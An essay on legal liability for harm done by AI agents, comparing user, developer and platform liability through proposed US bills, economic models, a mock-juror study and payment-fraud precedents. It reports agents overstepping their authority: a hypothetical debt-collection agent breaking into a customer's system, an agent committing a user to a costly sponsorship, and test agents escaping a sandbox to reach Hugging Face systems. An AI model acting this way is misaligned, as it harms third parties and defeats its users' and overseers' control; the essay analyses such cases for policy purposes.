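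Hawley has a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. That fits the invoice break-in, but an agent could forge a court order to frighten a debtor without any hacking skills. Courts would also have to decide which limits are reasonable, which brings back an inquiry much like negligence, although it would concern one precaution instead of the developer's conduct as a whole.

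Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is the closest counterpart to strict user liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. Stanciuc says developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers would then have the same reason to limit risky uses of their models as careful users have under strict liability.

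The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would hold developers strictly liable only for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and are powerful enough to cause such harm. It would exempt platforms and users, and void any contract that forced them to reimburse the developer.

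The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period. One destroyed set of records worth $400,000 falls far short, but if the same flaw caused that loss at 2,500 firms within a year, the total would reach $1 billion, provided courts counted the records as property. The developer would then be strictly liable for a pattern that no single user could have noticed. If the flaw caused only 2,000 such losses, the total would be $800 million, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary law.

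| Proposal | What makes the developer liable | The invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | The developer pays if the customer proves one of these |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Failure to put reasonable limits on hacking skills | The developer pays if its limits were unreasonable |
| Draft CLAIM Act | Harm by its agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | The developer probably pays |
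| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Catastrophic harm by one of the most powerful models | No claim, unless the loss is part of a catastrophe |

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models. A March 2026 discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would put a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

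### Pearson's shield for users

Pearson's proposal is nearly the reverse of strict user liability. A user whose AI system commits a tort would not be liable for negligence. The victim would have to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the possibility of the harm occurred to the user, who ignored it. Pearson calls this a negligence shield and illustrates the need for it with an elderly blogger who publishes a scandalous story, unaware that an AI tool has invented it.

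A victim could remove the shield in three situations:

- The user has technical expertise or knowledge in AI.
- The same model has already committed a similar tort or crime under that user's supervision.
- The user deliberately chose a model obviously designed to be dangerous.

In each of these cases, the user could again be liable for negligence. The developer, or the company that brought the model to market if that was a different company, would be liable for everyone else's negligence. Pearson would not make either company pay for harm that users cause recklessly or intentionally.

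The owner of the invoice firm would probably keep the shield, because they have no training in AI, have had no trouble with this model before and were using an ordinary business tool. The platform that sold the agent would become the main target. But if the owner knew that the same model had already committed a break-in on the firm's behalf, the customer could sue the firm for carelessly running it again.

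Users lose protection by understanding AI, which gives them an incentive not to learn about it. A small firm that sends its bookkeeper on a course about agents may end up worse off in court than a competitor that learns nothing. Strict user liability would not penalise that knowledge.

Pearson's main precedent is also weak. A federal court declined to punish a lawyer who had filed citations to cases invented by Google's chatbot, because the lawyer had believed in good faith that the cases were real. That decision was about sanctions, and it left no injured third party to bear a loss.

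### Would firms train users to shift blame?

Pearson offers AI companies "an easy out". A company could make every new user complete a tutorial, which would give users the knowledge that removes their shield from liability. Pearson expects this to make companies think harder about their products and be more open about the risks. But the tutorial could also return liability to users without any change to the model.

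Suppose a platform's agents cause ten break-ins a year, for which the platform owes $4 million. A login check costing $1 million a year would prevent eight of them and save $3.2 million, so the platform would install it. Now suppose a $50,000 tutorial shifts three quarters of the liability to users without changing how they behave. The platform would then owe $1 million, and the login check would save it only $800,000, less than the check costs. It would run the tutorial and skip the check, and the ten break-ins a year would continue. Users like the invoice firm could not pay for many of these break-ins.

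Some firms would train users merely to shift blame, and the rule as Pearson describes it would reward them. But a tutorial could do some good if it taught users to keep the agent away from passwords. A legislature could keep that benefit by removing users' protection from liability only when the company showed that its training had reduced the kind of accident at issue.

Drug law has a comparable rule. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that a manufacturer can fulfill its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. But a doctor has years of training and makes a separate decision about each patient. Ten minutes of slides won't make the owner of a small firm an equivalent safeguard. The slides might also create liability that Pearson does not discuss. If they mentioned break-ins, and the owner remembered this and ran the agent anyway, the customer could argue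 that the owner was reckless.

### Innovation and untraceable defects

Critics of developer liability say it would slow useful work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Pearson raises the same objection to strict product liability, but later doubts that stricter rules would slow developers drastically, because competition and the prospect of enormous profits would keep them building.

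User liability also discourages innovation, but at the point of use. Pearson fears that ordinary people would stop experimenting with AI if they could be sued for careless use, and strict liability would deter them more. Under either rule, some of the lost use would have done more harm than good.

The objection is stronger for small developers and for those that give their models away. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a company that released an open model would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of it for five years. The company could not charge for the risk, inspect the logs of people who downloaded the model, or switch off their copies. Its safest course might be to release nothing, which would prevent some disasters but also many harmless uses, including safety research by people outside the large companies.

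Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods. Disclosure might help a doctor or lawyer choose a safer tool, but the legal protection would weaken developers' financial incentive to make one.

Defects are also hard to prove. Even researchers cannot say exactly why a large model produced a particular output, and Pearson points out that AI software often combines components from several sources. The customer may be certain that the agent destroyed its records but still have no way to identify a defect.

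The AI LEAD Act would partly solve the problem of proving a defect. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. A break-in during routine debt collection looks like such an incident. Under strict developer liability, the customer would not need to prove a defect at all, only which company's model was running.

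Opacity is therefore a good reason not to make victims prove a defect, but a poor reason to make users pay instead of developers. It is a particular problem for Pearson, who does not clearly say what a victim must prove against a developer once the shield protects the user. If the victim must prove negligence, a customer's claim against the firm could fail because the shield protects it, and the claim against the developer could fail because nobody can explain the model.

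### Why the platform

The company that hosts an agent controls many things that the owner and developer do not. In the invoice case, the platform decided which permissions the firm could grant and whether the agent had to ask before logging in to an outside system. Its logs recorded each step. If the platform had been monitoring the agent, it could have suspended the agent after the tenth guessed password, before any records were reached. A developer that licenses its model to the platform may see none of this activity, and the owner may have been asleep while the agent was running.

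Platforms can also compare customers. If one debt collection firm's agent keeps trying to enter other people's systems and thousands of other firms' agents do not, the platform can notice the difference and restrict that firm or charge it more.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2021) analyses a similar problem. In its model, a platform connects users with firms, some of which are harmful. If the firms can pay for the harm they do, making them liable is enough to keep the harmful ones away, and platform liability adds nothing. If the firms are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay in full, platform liability gives the platform a reason to raise its price, which drives off harmful firms, and to spend money on detecting and removing them. The best amount of platform liability may be less than the full loss. The platform in the model is a marketplace rather than a host of agents, but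 the invoice firm resembles the model's judgment-proof firms.

Platform liability is limited because some agents have no platform. A user can run an agent on a home computer with open software, and nobody else can suspend it. A platform may also be a small company building on a large developer's model. The law could hold the platform liable and let it recover its losses from the developer by contract, but the Future of Life Institute complains that developers use those same contracts to push liability away. The choice of which company to hold liable matters less when both are solvent and can bargain as equals.

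*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian case about an airline's chatbot, gives only limited support to platform liability. The chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable in negligence because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada was using the software in its own business, so its role was that of the user in the invoice case, and the victim was a customer who relied on a statement on the airline's own website. The tribunal did not address whether a hosting company must pay when somebody else's agent breaks into a stranger's computer.

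A draft AI AGENT Act from Senator Warner's office (2026) would require agents to act for their users with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person, avoid foreseeable harm to them, and keep real-time records of their actions for users to see. These duties resemble a trustee's and mainly protect the person who hired the agent. A debt collection agent could burgle the invoice firm's customer and still be serving the firm loyally. However, the records could help the customer if a court ordered the firm or the platform to produce them.

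### Sharing the loss by fault

Courts already divide damages among several careless defendants, so they do not have to assign the whole loss from an agent's actions to one party. Yao proposes using the agent's log to divide it. The log is a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and results. The court would look for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised, and ask who should have prevented that.

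Yao would have courts classify a harmful step by asking whether a person set the overall goal, whether a logged chain of smaller goals connected that goal to the step, whether the agent's permissions covered the step, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation. If a person controlled every step, Yao treats the AI system as a tool and would apply ordinary product law. If the agent chose its own means to the user's goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. If the agent pursued a new goal of its own, the user would not be liable and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

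In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as the agent's chosen means to an authorised goal. Heyneman's general request for access did not authorise a five-figure commitment, so the developer or platform may be liable for allowing one without a spending cap or a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly granted unlimited authority to make contracts would bear a share of the liability.

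The result would be similar for the invoice break-in. The break-in served the owner's goal, but the agent chose the method and entered a stranger's system without asking anyone. Under ordinary agency law, someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so the developer or platform would probably bear most of the loss if a careful company would have required confirmation.

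This is almost the opposite of the employer analogy, although both come from the same body of law. An employer is liable because it controls how the work is done, and Yao thinks a user who states only a goal has no such control. Supporters of user liability can reply that the user could have restricted the methods and chose not to. They can also point out that a victim can sue a human contractor but not an agent. Yao answers this second point by holding the developer or platform liable for missing safeguards, but if their safeguards were reasonable, the victim bears a loss that strict user liability would have covered.

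Logs are also weaker as evidence because the company most likely to be sued often controls them. Yao would let courts assume the worst when records are missing or selective, or shift the burden of proof to whoever ran the logging system. That would give platforms a reason to keep complete records even when the records hurt them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would go further. According to Representative Lieu's office, it would require companies to report certain serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

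### How mock jurors moved the blame

Dividing liability by fault depends on juries, and a jury may think the agent itself deserves some of the blame. An agent cannot pay, so someone else must cover its share. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on who that would be.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm involving AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (here, the developer and platform combined). The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and could revise them.

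Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. They did so most often in the stories where the deployer had helped cause the harm. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to an AI system because it had deleted important business data without checking with anyone.

Three participants began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When the AI system was removed, one gave all 15 points to the deployer. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third settled on 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, which reduced the deployer's share by 10 points.

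After the AI system was removed from the list of parties to blame, the victim or the user took on some of its share in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it (73%). That is the relevant count if the deployer should absorb all of the AI system's fault. If everyone's share may instead rise in proportion, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to blame people over companies, because the higher one includes participants who only kept the existing proportions. Even the lower figure may include some random variation, since the experiment had no comparison group that answered the question twice with the AI system still on the list.

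A developer that expects juries to move blame elsewhere has less reason to prevent the harm. This leakage can also reduce the victim's compensation. Suppose a jury divides fault for the invoice break-in equally between the firm and the platform, and each owes only its own share. The customer collects $200,000 from the platform and $50,000 from the firm, for a total of $250,000. If the jury moves another 20 points of fault from the platform to the firm, the platform owes $120,000 and the customer's total falls to $170,000.

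Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under that rule, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant at fault. The customer would then recover all $400,000 from the platform under either division. The rule would not help when blame leaked only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers on the broader measure, or when the platform had taken reasonable care.

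One worry about this rule is that jurors might assign a little fault to a rich company just so the victim gets paid. The final round of the experiment tested this for several rules with thresholds at which a small change in fault causes a large change in the money paid. After participants learned of the rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned about ordinary proportional rules. These results are reassuring, but participants decided alone, without lawyers arguing over the percentages, and for one of the rules the data could not exclude an effect of about 15 percentage points.

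### When the developer runs the agent

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Virtualization Review (2026), OpenAI said this happened during an internal cybersecurity test in which it had relaxed its normal restrictions. The agents exploited an unknown vulnerability, left the test environment and reached outside systems. Hugging Face said they accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that 700 agents were involved and that OpenAI has since admitted other incidents, including the leak of images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

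Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that nobody could yet say who was liable for break-ins by rogue AI agents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, platform and user, so it would have to pay under either strict user liability or strict developer liability. The uncertainty therefore cannot have been about which company to name in that case.

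California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Foreseeability and the adequacy of safeguards are questions of negligence. Under strict liability, Hugging Face could recover its losses without a court first deciding whether the safeguards were adequate. No ruling on their adequacy would establish how to divide a loss between OpenAI and an outside customer.

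Some rules aimed at developers might not cover this incident. Product liability ordinarily applies to products that a company sells or distributes, and the Institute for Law & AI describes the models in these break-ins as unreleased. The harm was also far below the thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's bill. Strict user liability would apply to OpenAI whether or not it ever sold the model, and OpenAI, unlike the invoice firm, can retrain the model and pay for the damage. Choosing between user and developer liability is difficult only when the developer lets somebody else run the agent.

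## Whether user liability changes how agents are designed

A firm that rents an AI agent cannot retrain it. Strict user liability can therefore improve the agent's design only if users who expect to pay for accidents prefer safer agents and developers find it profitable to sell them. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyzes when this happens. It considers products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers, which can injure people who dealt with neither the manufacturer nor the customer using the product.

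### Hay and Spier's model

Competing manufacturers sell a dangerous product at cost. Each manufacturer spends x per unit on safety, for example on a mechanical gun lock. The customer can see how safe the product is before buying it, and then spends y on using it carefully. The probability that a unit injures a third party is p(x, y), which falls as x or y rises. An injury costs the victim d. The customer can pay at most their wealth, w, while manufacturers can always pay in full.

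Apart from ordinary production costs, the cost to society of one unit is

p(x, y) × d + x + y

which is the expected harm plus what both parties spend on precautions. In the ideal outcome this sum is as low as possible, and people use the product only when it is worth more to them than its full cost.

Under Hay and Spier's Proposition 1, making customers alone liable produces the ideal outcome if they can pay for all the harm they cause, so that w is at least as large as d. Customers take the right amount of care because every injury they avoid saves them its full cost. They will also pay extra for any safety feature that saves more in expected damages than it adds to the price. The manufacturer therefore designs the product as if it had to pay the damages itself, because leaving out such a feature would lose it sales.

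All of this fails when w is smaller than d. The customer treats an injury as costing only w, so they take too little care, refuse to pay for worthwhile safety features and use the product too much. Manufacturers sell a cheap and dangerous product because their customers want one. According to Proposition 2, the best strict liability rule in this case is "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the manufacturer pays whatever the customer cannot, as the developer does under residual developer liability.

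The manufacturer adds its expected payments to the price. The price increase and the customer's own expected damages together cover the full expected harm, so manufacturers choose the right safety features and customers buy the right quantity. Customers still take too little care, because careful and careless customers pay the same price. Hay and Spier make the customer pay first so that customers have some reason to take care, since they would have none if the manufacturer paid everything.

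A tax on the product or compulsory insurance for its users could also raise the cost of using it, but neither alone would give a manufacturer enough reason to improve the design.

### The invoice firm's choices

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the invoice-chasing agent has a 1% chance each year of destroying records worth $400,000. The developer could halve that risk by adding a login safeguard that costs $600 a year. The user could also check the agent's plans, at $400 a year, which would cut whatever risk remains by a quarter.

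| Precautions | Spending | Yearly risk | Expected harm | Total social cost | Total cost to a user with $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $500 |
| Checking only | $400 | 0.75% | $3,000 | $3,400 | $775 |
| Safeguard only | $600 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $2,600 | $850 |
| Both | $1,000 | 0.375% | $1,500 | $2,500 | $1,187.50 |

Society does best with both precautions. The last column shows the user's expected cost if only the user is liable and the agent's price includes the cost of the safeguard. For a user with $50,000, taking no precautions is the cheapest choice, but it is the worst one for everyone else.

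The safeguard reduces the chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points, so it is worth $600 only to users who stand to lose more than $120,000. Once the safeguard is in place, checking reduces the chance by another 0.125 percentage points, which is worth $400 only to users who stand to lose more than $320,000. Under user-only liability, a user with less than $120,000 buys neither precaution, a user with between $120,000 and $320,000 buys only the safeguard, and a user with more than $320,000 buys both.

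The firm would also use the agent too much. If the agent saved it $1,000 a year, the owner would expect to gain $500 after damages, but society would lose a net $3,000 because the expected harm is $4,000.

Under residual developer liability, the developer would owe $350,000 of each $400,000 loss. It would spend the $600 on the safeguard because doing so would save it $1,750 a year in expected damages. The owner still would not check the agent's plans, because checking would cost $400 and save the owner only $62.50. Total social cost would fall from $4,000 to $2,600, which is $100 more than the ideal. The agent's price would rise by $2,350, so a firm that saved only $1,000 a year by using it would go back to writing letters.

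Wealthy users can also underestimate risk. Suppose a company with millions in assets believes the yearly risk is 0.1% when it is actually 1%. The safeguard then appears to save it $200 a year and checking $100, so it pays for neither. Hay and Spier acknowledge in a footnote that user-only liability may not produce the ideal outcome if customers misjudge risks.

Residual developer liability would not fix this. The company can pay the full $400,000, so the developer would owe nothing, and no customer would ask for the safeguard. If the developer were liable for the whole loss, it would add the safeguard as long as it knew the true risk, but the company would have no financial reason to check the agent's plans. Residual liability suits users who understand the risk but cannot cover the loss. When users can pay but underestimate the risk, full developer liability gives the developer a stronger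 reason to improve the design.

### When users differ

Proposition 2 applies to customers who are equally wealthy and equally likely to cause harm. Hay and Spier give two exceptions in which residual liability can make society worse off than user-only liability.

The first case concerns customers who differ in how much harm they cause. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. None of its customers can pay damages, 99% of them never hurt anyone, and the other 1% cause $300 of harm each. The harmless customers value the product at $12.99 and the harmful ones at $310.01, so both groups value it at more than it costs society. If the manufacturer owes nothing, the price is $10 and everybody buys. Under residual liability, the manufacturer must pay the damages its customers can't. It expects these to average $3 per customer, so it must charge $13. That is one cent more than the product is worth to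 the harmless customers, so they stop buying it. The price then rises to $310, which the harmful customers are still willing to pay. The same injuries happen as before, but 99% of customers have lost a useful product.

Something similar could happen with agents. A debt collector who earns money from every run may accept a price rise that drives away someone who uses the agent to write birthday messages. But Hay and Spier assume that the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart, whereas a platform that sees their tasks can charge the debt collector more. The problem also disappears if harmful customers are more sensitive to price than others, in which case residual liability works better than user-only liability.

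The second exception arises when customers differ in wealth. Under residual liability, a developer owes nothing when a rich user's agent causes harm but pays most of the loss when a poor user's agent does. The developer would like to charge poor users more, but if it cannot identify them, they will pretend to be rich to get the lower price. In the model, manufacturers respond by selling two versions. Poor customers buy one with sensible safety features, at a price that includes the expected damages, while rich customers buy one with so many safety features that poor customers don't want to pay for it.

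In the invoice example, a user with no assets would pay an extra $2,600, made up of $600 for the safeguard and $2,000 for expected damages. The version for rich users would need $2,600 worth of safety features to keep users without assets from switching to it, even though $600 was enough. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is still the better rule if a large enough share of customers cannot pay. Platforms could reduce the waste by asking users for proof of assets or insurance.

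Neither exception makes third parties less safe than they would be under user-only liability. In the first, harm stays the same or falls, but some harmless uses disappear. In the second, rich users buy more safety than it is worth. Hay and Spier count both as losses because they measure society's total welfare. These losses are good reasons to worry that residual developer liability reduces welfare, but not that it causes more accidents.

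### Safety that buyers cannot see

In the model, user liability improves designs because customers know exactly how safe each product is. Users of agents do not know this, and they can learn little from their own accident records. With the invented risks above, a firm would have a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident if its agent lacked the safeguard, and a 95% chance if the agent had it. A developer can also change the AI model after the user has chosen it, whereas a lawnmower manufacturer cannot change a mower it has sold.

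In *Security Economics*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2012) summarises the economist George Akerlof's argument that used cars sell at a discount because buyers, unlike sellers, can't tell the good ones from the bad ones. Anderson thought this applied even more to security products. A developer that spends $600 on a safeguard has the same problem if its rivals can advertise their agents as equally safe without spending the money. Independent testing or an insurer's accident data could help buyers tell the difference.

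The assumption of competition also fits agents poorly. Only a few companies train the strongest models, and software markets often reward whoever arrives first. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson described the prevailing attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considered this rational in a market where customers find it expensive to switch and each new customer makes the product more useful to the others. Security also made work harder for the programmers whose applications a company needed to attract. An agent that asks before each login would have a similar disadvantage against one that logs in without asking.

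Hay and Spier say that residual liability would still change prices in a less competitive market, though perhaps not efficiently. They also assume that victims can collect damages without legal costs. In practice, a second claim against the developer makes sense only if the amount the user cannot pay is large enough to justify the litigation, as $350,000 probably is.

In one respect, developer and platform liability suits agents better than it suits guns. Hay and Spier would have customers pay first because customers can observe a product's safety features, but manufacturers cannot observe or control how carefully customers use the product. With hosted agents, the situation is nearly reversed, because the user cannot inspect the model, while the platform can see which permissions the user grants and whether anyone reviews the agent's plans.

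That could close the $100 gap in the invoice example. Once the safeguard is in place, checking saves the owner $62.50 a year in expected damages and saves the developer $437.50. If the developer or platform could verify the checking, it could offer the owner a $400 discount for doing it, and both sides would be better off. But it would be hard to verify that the owner had read the plans and not just clicked through them.

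### Accident costs in an AI supply chain

A business that builds a service on someone else's model may be able to do some safety training itself. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version of the model, only the businesses face fines or lose reputation when such accidents happen.

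The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. It then bargains separately with each business over the fee for using the model. Each business can add its own safety data before competing for customers. If the provider collects n examples and a business adds k, the business has the equivalent of k + n^ρ examples of its own data. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less relevant to the business than the business's own data. More data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns.

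The provider has no accident costs, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model, which supports the claim that user liability influences designers. But the incentive is weaker for the provider because it pays for all of its safety training and gets only part of the benefit through bargaining. Suppose the provider charges by subscription, captures half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is one half. As long as the businesses are still adding data of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter as much safety data as would maximise the industry's combined profit. The businesses would gain as a group by paying the provider to collect more, but each one bargains with it separately.

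Within that range, the provider's low spending does not make the finished services less safe, because each business spends enough to make up for it. But the travel agencies all pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. The owner of the invoice firm has neither the data nor the skill to do that work, so users like this go without any precaution the provider leaves out.

Tsoy also considers what happens when the provider becomes liable. If a regulator splits existing accident costs between the provider and the businesses, safety spending and profits do not change, because the provider raises its fees to recover its share. Adding new liability has two opposite effects. The provider and the businesses have more to gain from preventing accidents, but the technology becomes less profitable, which reduces the return on making it safer. The first effect is larger when safety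 training can prevent most of the accidents covered by the new liability.

When the user and developer are both solvent companies that understand the risk, a legislature can make either one liable and get roughly the same result. The result differs for the invoice firm, which could never have paid the last $350,000. Making the developer pay that amount creates new liability for the developer rather than splitting the firm's existing costs, so it should increase safety spending if training can prevent break-ins.

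Tsoy also finds that the provider invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per unit of text processed, because per-unit charges discourage use and leave less profit to share. The results change little when several providers compete, but a business that switches to an open model loses the benefit of the provider's continuing safety work.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. Failures in which an agent discovers a new way around its safeguards may not decline so steadily. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, although an appendix adds it.

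### Contracts that move the loss

After a court has decided who must compensate the victim, a contract between the developer and the user can shift the loss again. It can limit what the developer owes the user, and it can include an indemnity, which requires the user to reimburse the developer for damages the developer has paid. Neither term can bind the customer in the invoice case, because the customer never signed a contract with the developer.

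The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void such indemnities for the most powerful models. It would also ban liability waivers and forced arbitration. How much an indemnity weakens developer liability depends on who signs it. The invoice firm's promise to reimburse the developer is worth at most $50,000, so the developer would still bear the other $350,000 and have good reason to add the safeguard.

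An indemnity from a rich and well-informed user is also fairly harmless, because it restores the user-only liability recommended in Proposition 1. The harm comes from indemnities given by rich users who underestimate the risk. In the invented example, the expected loss from destroyed records is $4,000 a year, but a company that believes the risk is a tenth of its true size expects to lose only $400. If the developer offers $1,000 off the price in return for an indemnity, both sides will think they have gained. The developer then has nothing to gain from adding the safeguard, and the company doesn't know it needs one.

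A ban on indemnities would therefore matter more for established businesses that are new to agents than for one-person firms, even though people usually describe small firms as the ones needing protection.

### Who paid for fraud at cash machines

Payment systems provide some evidence, because banks design them, the public uses them, and the rules on who pays for fraud have differed between countries and over time. The comparison with agents is imperfect because most fraud victims are the banks' own customers, not third parties.

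In the early 1990s, Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the bank was presumed right unless the customer could prove it wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

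Anderson was puzzled that American banks spent less on security than British banks, even though they had more liability. In 2000 the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had become lazy because the law shielded them from the consequences of bad security, while American banks had a reason to find out which precautions worked. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) argues that systems often fail because the organisations defending them do not bear the full costs of failure.

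The four countries also differed in their banks, courts and criminals, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to liability. It does count against the idea that customers who bear the losses will force companies to improve security. British cardholders were losing their own money, which is a stronger motive than fear of a lawsuit, and the banks still let security get worse. The cardholders could not see which bank had the safer machines.

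Anderson's 2001 paper also gives an example of harm to third parties, in which criminals took over many people's computers and used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. Varian observed that a person might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. He wanted the operators of the networks where the traffic originated to pay for the harm. They could then press their users to install protective software or include it in the subscription. Platforms that host agents are in a similar position to these operators.

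### The American switch to chip cards

In October 2015, the big American card networks changed who paid for counterfeit-card purchases in shops. Until then, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Under the new rule, the shop or its bank bore it if the card had a chip but the shop could read only the magnetic stripe. Shops could avoid this liability by installing chip readers, and many did. Counterfeit fraud fell sharply at those shops, while criminals turned more to online purchases, which don't use the chip.

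Banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, and online shopping was growing anyway, so the rule did not cause all of the gains or all of the harm that followed. Its design is still instructive because it placed the loss on whichever side had not adopted a known precaution, regardless of who had been careless in a particular case. A comparable rule for agents might make the platform liable if it had not provided a login safeguard, and the user liable if they had switched it off.

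A liability rule that names a precaution needs one that everyone can identify and that works. Chip cards had already been used in Europe for years when card networks introduced such a rule in the United States. Banks and most shops could also pay for fraud losses and had accepted the networks' rules in advance, which helped. Nobody has yet found an equivalent precaution for agents, and a rule that named one could leave developers little reason to look for a better one.

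### Refunds for British scam victims

Britain has run a larger and more recent test. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example to pay for goods that do not exist. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023. Since 7 October 2024 payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. The planned limit was £415,000, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, but the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected.

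Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, compared the first months under the rule with April to December 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21%, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scams fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025 as smaller scams became more common.

Many firms also improved the software that looks for suspicious payments and for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Some began to hold risky payments for review, or had specialist staff phone customers to help them recognise the scam. One firm that had not previously reimbursed most victims called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive led a review of its defences, and its losses were about 50% below forecast.

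The pattern across firms supports the view that liability caused some of this. Some large banks already refunded many victims under a voluntary code, so the rule changed little for them on payments their own customers sent to criminals. They mostly refined their existing controls, while firms outside the code more often built new ones. All firms became liable for scam payments that their accounts received, and several said this strengthened the case for spending on controls for incoming payments. Slides from the same evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), show that the firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule improved the most. Part of that may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better ones in the next.

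There are several other reasons for caution about the 21% figure:

- The rule covered the whole market at once, so there was no unaffected group of firms to compare.
- Firms knew the final rule in December 2023 and may have started to change before it took effect.
- Some firms adopted a service that checks the recipient's name during the same period, although the largest banks had used it since 2020.
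- The main estimate counts only scams that victims reported within six months, and investment scams can take a year and a half to come to light.
- Criminals may have moved elsewhere. Losses from international scams outside the rule rose by £39 million a year.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, is unconvinced and points out that its own figures show APP fraud rising by 19% in 2025. It counts cases in the year a firm closes them, so its figure includes many scams that began before the rule, as well as business and international payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics dates each scam by its payment, which is the better way to judge a new rule's effect but misses scams that victims haven't yet discovered. It says the two sets of data agree once it counts claims in a comparable way and leaves out investment scams.

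UK Finance also complains that only banks reimburse scam victims, even though most scams start online or by phone, so the companies that could stop scams at their source pay nothing. User liability for agents would have the same flaw if an accident began with a fault in the model. The PSR says it will publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

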